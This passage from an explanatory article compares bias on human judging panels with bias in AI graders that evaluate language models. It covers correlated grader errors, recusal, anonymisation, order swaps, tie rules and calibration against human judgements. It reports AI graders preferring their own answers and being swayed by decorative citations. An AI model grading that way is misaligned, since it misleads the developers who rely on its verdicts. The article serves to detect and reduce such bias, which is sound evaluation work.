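The simulation probably overstates the protection, because it assumes that every round is equally hard to judge. If each of the two fair judges misreads a round 10 percent of the time, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one of them will agree with a biased judge who scores it for the wrong boxer. If the round is so close that each fair judge is equally likely to pick either boxer, the chance is 75 percent. At least one fair judge would therefore often agree with a biased judge who favors a boxer only in the closest rounds.

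A developer faces the same choice when several AI graders compare two models over many tasks. If each grader names an overall winner, a biased grader can change its overall verdict by favoring one model in a few near-ties. The developer can instead take the majority verdict on each task first, so that a biased call on a near-tie counts only when another grader agrees.

### Why extra AI graders add little

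This protection depends on the graders making different mistakes. Yang and colleagues, whose order-swap tests used deliberately misleading pairs of answers, also had AI graders vote in panels. They measured the correlation between the graders' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the graders always make the same mistakes. When one model voted repeatedly on those pairs, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 in the MiniMax family. Increasing the panel from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

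If K graders' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average vote varies at random as much as the average of this many independent graders:

equivalent number of independent graders = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between graders' errors is 0.7, five graders are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 1.43. If each grader is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of five independent graders would be right 94 percent of the time. In the statistical model that Yang and colleagues used, a correlation of 0.7 reduces that to 81 percent. Panels that combined different AI models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

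Voting can strengthen a bias that all the graders share. Suppose five graders each pick the same favored side in 60 percent of near-ties. If their other errors are independent, the majority will pick that side in 68 percent of near-ties, because voting cancels some of the random error but not the shared bias.

A panel helps more when only one grader is biased. Averaging three graders' scores cuts the effect of that grader's bias to a third. A majority vote works less well in near-ties. When two answers are equally good, two fair graders with independent errors disagree half the time, and the biased grader then has the deciding vote.

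### Keeping interested graders off the panel

Because trimming leaves most of a judge's bias in place, Liu and Shen recommend keeping judges from the leading skaters' countries off the panel where possible. The ISU already has a similar rule for the Olympic technical panel, whose members cannot serve in a discipline if their country's skaters are expected to finish in the top five.

Their second choice is to have judges from all of the leading countries or from none. These two arrangements are equivalent only if the judges' biases cancel. In the simulated Milan rhythm dances, for example, the French couple won far more often with both the French and American judges on the panel than with neither, because the actual French judge had shown more bias than the American judge was likely to.

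If organisers excluded judges from the leading skaters' countries, most of the remaining judges would still have compatriots further down the standings, and so would have a reason to mark down those skaters' rivals. Organisers would also have to predict who the leaders will be, and would lose judges from the countries with the strongest skating traditions.

International cricket took a similar approach when it replaced home-country umpires with neutral ones, who have no national tie to either side but still work in front of the home crowd. A neutral official can also prefer one side, as Dagaev and colleagues found among soccer referees from formerly communist countries.

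For AI graders, the equivalent rule is to choose a grader unrelated to the models it compares. Yang and colleagues tried to do this in their study of self-preference, which used quality scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They excluded both graders' model families from the models they tested, but they included two Gemma models, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini. Excluding a grader's family by name may therefore miss related models.

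### Hiding the judge and hiding the competitor

Zitzewitz found no sign that panels became fairer when the International Skating Union hid which judge gave which mark. He compared 16 events before the 2002 scandal with 23 later ones that used the same scoring system. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel was 20 percent larger in the later events, but the difference was not statistically significant.

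Panels had also grown from an average of 8.4 judges to 11.1. Zitzewitz estimates that this should have reduced the advantage by about 6 percent, so secrecy looks slightly worse after adjusting for panel size. Secrecy did not clearly end vote trading either. In later events, under the new scoring system, skaters still scored slightly higher when a compatriot was judging a different discipline at the same competition.

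The ISU had promised to monitor judges itself. Zitzewitz argues that a single internal monitor is easier for interested parties to influence than many competing outsiders. He suggests publishing the marks as a ready-made dataset, which would help outsiders look for bias without making corrupt deals easier to enforce. The compatriot premium roughly halved in the decade after the ISU began naming judges again in 2016, but sanctions and stricter reviews probably contributed.

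Hiding the competitor's identity removes the information that favouritism depends on and still lets outsiders check the judge. A skating judge cannot avoid seeing who is skating, but a developer can easily remove the models' names before an AI grader reads their answers. The developer can also keep a record of which grader gave each verdict.

Removing names is not enough to prevent bias if the grader reacts to a model's style. In Yang and colleagues' study, graders saw no names, but some still strongly preferred their own answers to others of about equal quality.

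### Order swaps and separate criteria

Grading each pair of answers in both orders can correct position bias as well as detect it. Suppose a grader adds 0.3 to whichever answer comes first, and answer A is better by 0.1. A leads by 0.4 when it comes first and trails by 0.2 when it comes second. Averaging the two gaps cancels the bias, and A wins by 0.1. A developer who has only the two contradictory verdicts usually calls a tie, which favors neither position but loses the information that A is better.

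Soumik tested the second method on 400 comparisons that people had also judged. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the human verdicts by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. Combining order swapping, a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, and both gains remained significant after the correction. With this combination, Flash agreed with people 71.0 percent of the time at about a tenth of a cent per comparison, while Claude agreed 69.5 percent of the time at roughly 15 times the cost.

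Those gains do not measure how much bias the methods removed, because people had called some of the pairs ties and a grader could agree with them more often by declaring more ties. Order swaps do not reduce self-preference, because a grader's own answer has the same style in either position.

When Yang and colleagues had four models score answers by separate criteria, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5 percent. There were five criteria, including depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won at least three won overall. The researchers still swapped the order of the answers. The models remained about as good at recognising clearly better answers. Asking for reasoning without separate criteria sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

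The average depends heavily on LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9 percent. The other three models' reductions averaged about 19 percent. Scoring criteria separately helps if the grader's bias affects some judgements more than others. But if a bias toward its own style makes the grader rate an answer as clearer, deeper and more logical, it can still decide three of the five votes.

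### What happens if a coin decides the close cases?

Even if bias mainly changes near-ties, settling them by a coin flip helps very little when the biased grader decides which cases are ties.

Take the earlier grader with a bias of 0.1 and no random errors, comparing candidates whose quality gaps have a standard deviation of 1. It declares a tie whenever the candidates seem to differ by less than 0.5. Because the bias adds 0.1 to the gap that the grader sees, it changes what happens at both edges of this band:

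- If the favoured candidate is ahead by 0.4 to 0.5, the grader should call a tie but declares a win. The candidate's chance of winning rises from one-half to one.
- If the favoured candidate is behind by 0.5 to 0.6, the grader should declare a loss but calls a tie. The candidate's chance of winning rises from zero to one-half.

Each edge contains a strip of cases 0.1 wide, and the favoured side gains half a win per case. If t is the gap at the edge of the band and f(t) is the density of quality gaps there, the two strips together give:

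extra results for the favoured side ≈ b × f(t)

Without ties, the favoured side gained b × f(0), or 4.0 percent of results. With ties it still gains 3.5 percent, because the normal curve is fairly flat near its centre. Its density at 0.5 is 0.352, only about 12 percent below the 0.399 at zero. But a coin toss now decides 38 percent of all cases, which lowers average quality by 0.047 per decision. That is more than twenty times the 0.002 lost to the bias without ties.

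The rule works much better if an independent measure decides which cases are close. The grader then doesn't decide any case with a true gap below 0.5, and a bias of 0.1 is too small to reverse the others. If the grader also makes random errors, the bias can still change the result in some cases with a true gap of 0.5 or more.

| Who decides what counts as a tie | Extra results for the favoured side, no noise | Extra results, noise of 0.5 |
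|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there are no ties | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| The biased grader | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| An accurate independent measure | 0% | 0.9% |

A developer with an accurate measure of quality would not need the grader. But a less accurate measure can still show that two answers are close, even if it can't show which is better, as when two programs pass the same tests. Most of the benefit disappears if the measure comes from another AI grader with the same bias.

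In a ranking based on many tasks, the developer can give each side half a win instead of flipping a coin. This has the same average effect on bias but makes the ranking depend less on luck.

### When graders call real differences ties

Telling an AI grader to ignore a bias can also make it declare too many ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested AI graders for a bias toward citations. They made pairs of answers with the same content, then added source titles and similar decoration to one answer in each pair. Under a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8 percent of the time on one set of questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it about half the time.

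In other test pairs, the plain answer was better. When it was only slightly more specific, a difference people mostly called a tie, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 50.5 percent of the time. When the decorated answer left out a necessary reasoning step, the results imply that GPT-5.5 and Claude chose the plain one essentially every time. For GPT-5.5, citations therefore had a large effect when the answers were equal and almost none when one was moderately better, as expected from a bias of fixed size.

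Stricter prompts stopped the graders from rewarding citations, but also made them miss real differences. Two people, judging independently, agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of the 100 moderate-gap pairs. When the prompt told graders to put correctness first, Claude chose the better answer in 71.5 percent of comparisons and DeepSeek in 79.0 percent, and nearly all the rest were ties. Under the strictest prompt, which required ties, those two models chose the better answer in only 11 to 15 percent of comparisons, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 percent.

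The problem with the strict prompts appeared only when the gap between answers was moderate. A test that used only identical content would have made the prompts look completely successful, because a tie is the right verdict there. A test that used only obviously wrong answers would also have missed the problem, because accuracy on those stayed at 93 percent or higher.

Zhao and colleagues avoided most of the loss by splitting the work into two steps. First, a model rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, how complete its reasoning is and any unsupported claims, leaving out the citation display. The grader then compares the two records. With this method, the three commercial models chose the better answer in 97 to 100 percent of moderate-gap comparisons, but it cost more than five times as much as a single comparison. Because the model in the first step also notes missing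 support, it may already do much of the grading, and any bias at that stage would carry over into the records.

### Correcting verdicts against human judgements

A developer can also correct a grader's verdicts afterwards, without changing the grader. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that compares the grader's stated confidence that one answer is better with people's choices. It does this within groups of cases, such as those where one answer is longer or comes from the grader's own model family, and lowers the grader's confidence where it is too high on average. It checks each group at several levels of confidence, because overconfidence at one level can cancel out underconfidence at another in the average.

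Suppose a grader's confidence in its own family's answers is consistently 7 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 7 points reverses a verdict if the grader's confidence was 55 percent, because it falls to 48, but not if it was 90 percent. The correction therefore changes only close calls. On five sets of human preferences, it reduced bias and made the graders more accurate.

The method works best on biases that the developer names in advance. It can correct others only if its numerical summary of the text captures the pattern of errors. It treats human preferences as the standard, so it will preserve any bias that people share with the grader. It also needs enough human judgements in each group, and rare kinds of comparison may have too few.

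### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What it limits | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Extreme marks from one judge | Most of a typical bias, and biases that several judges share | Slightly more random error |
| Median | Extreme marks, more tightly than trimming | Most of a typical bias, and a majority acting together | About 22% more random error with nine judges |
| Majority verdict on each round or task | A judge who tips just enough rounds to win one card | Close rounds where another judge makes the same mistake | A change to a familiar scoring rule |
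| Panel of AI graders | Random errors, and a bias that only one grader has | Shared biases and errors | One or more calls per grader |
| Recusal | Bias from known ties | Hidden ties and shared tastes | Fewer experienced graders |
| Recording who gave each mark | Bias that outsiders can measure | Biases that nobody tests for | Judges are more exposed to pressure |
| Hiding the competitor | Bias that depends on a name | Preferences for a recognisable style | Small for AI graders, but impractical in many sports |
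| Order swap | Position bias | Any bias that follows the answer | Twice as many calls |
| Separate criteria | Part of self-preference | A preference that affects most of the criteria | Longer grading |
| Coin flip when the grader calls a tie | About 12% of the bias's effect in the example | Bias at the edges of the tie band | Chance decides many real differences |
| Coin flip when an independent measure finds a tie | Most of the bias's effect on near-ties | Noisy verdicts outside the band, and bias in the measure | A second measure, and chance still decides many cases |
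| Removing style before grading | Bias towards presentation | Bias in the rewriting step | More than five times the price of one comparison |
| Correction against human judgements | Biases in the groups the developer names | Biases that people share | Human judgements for every group |
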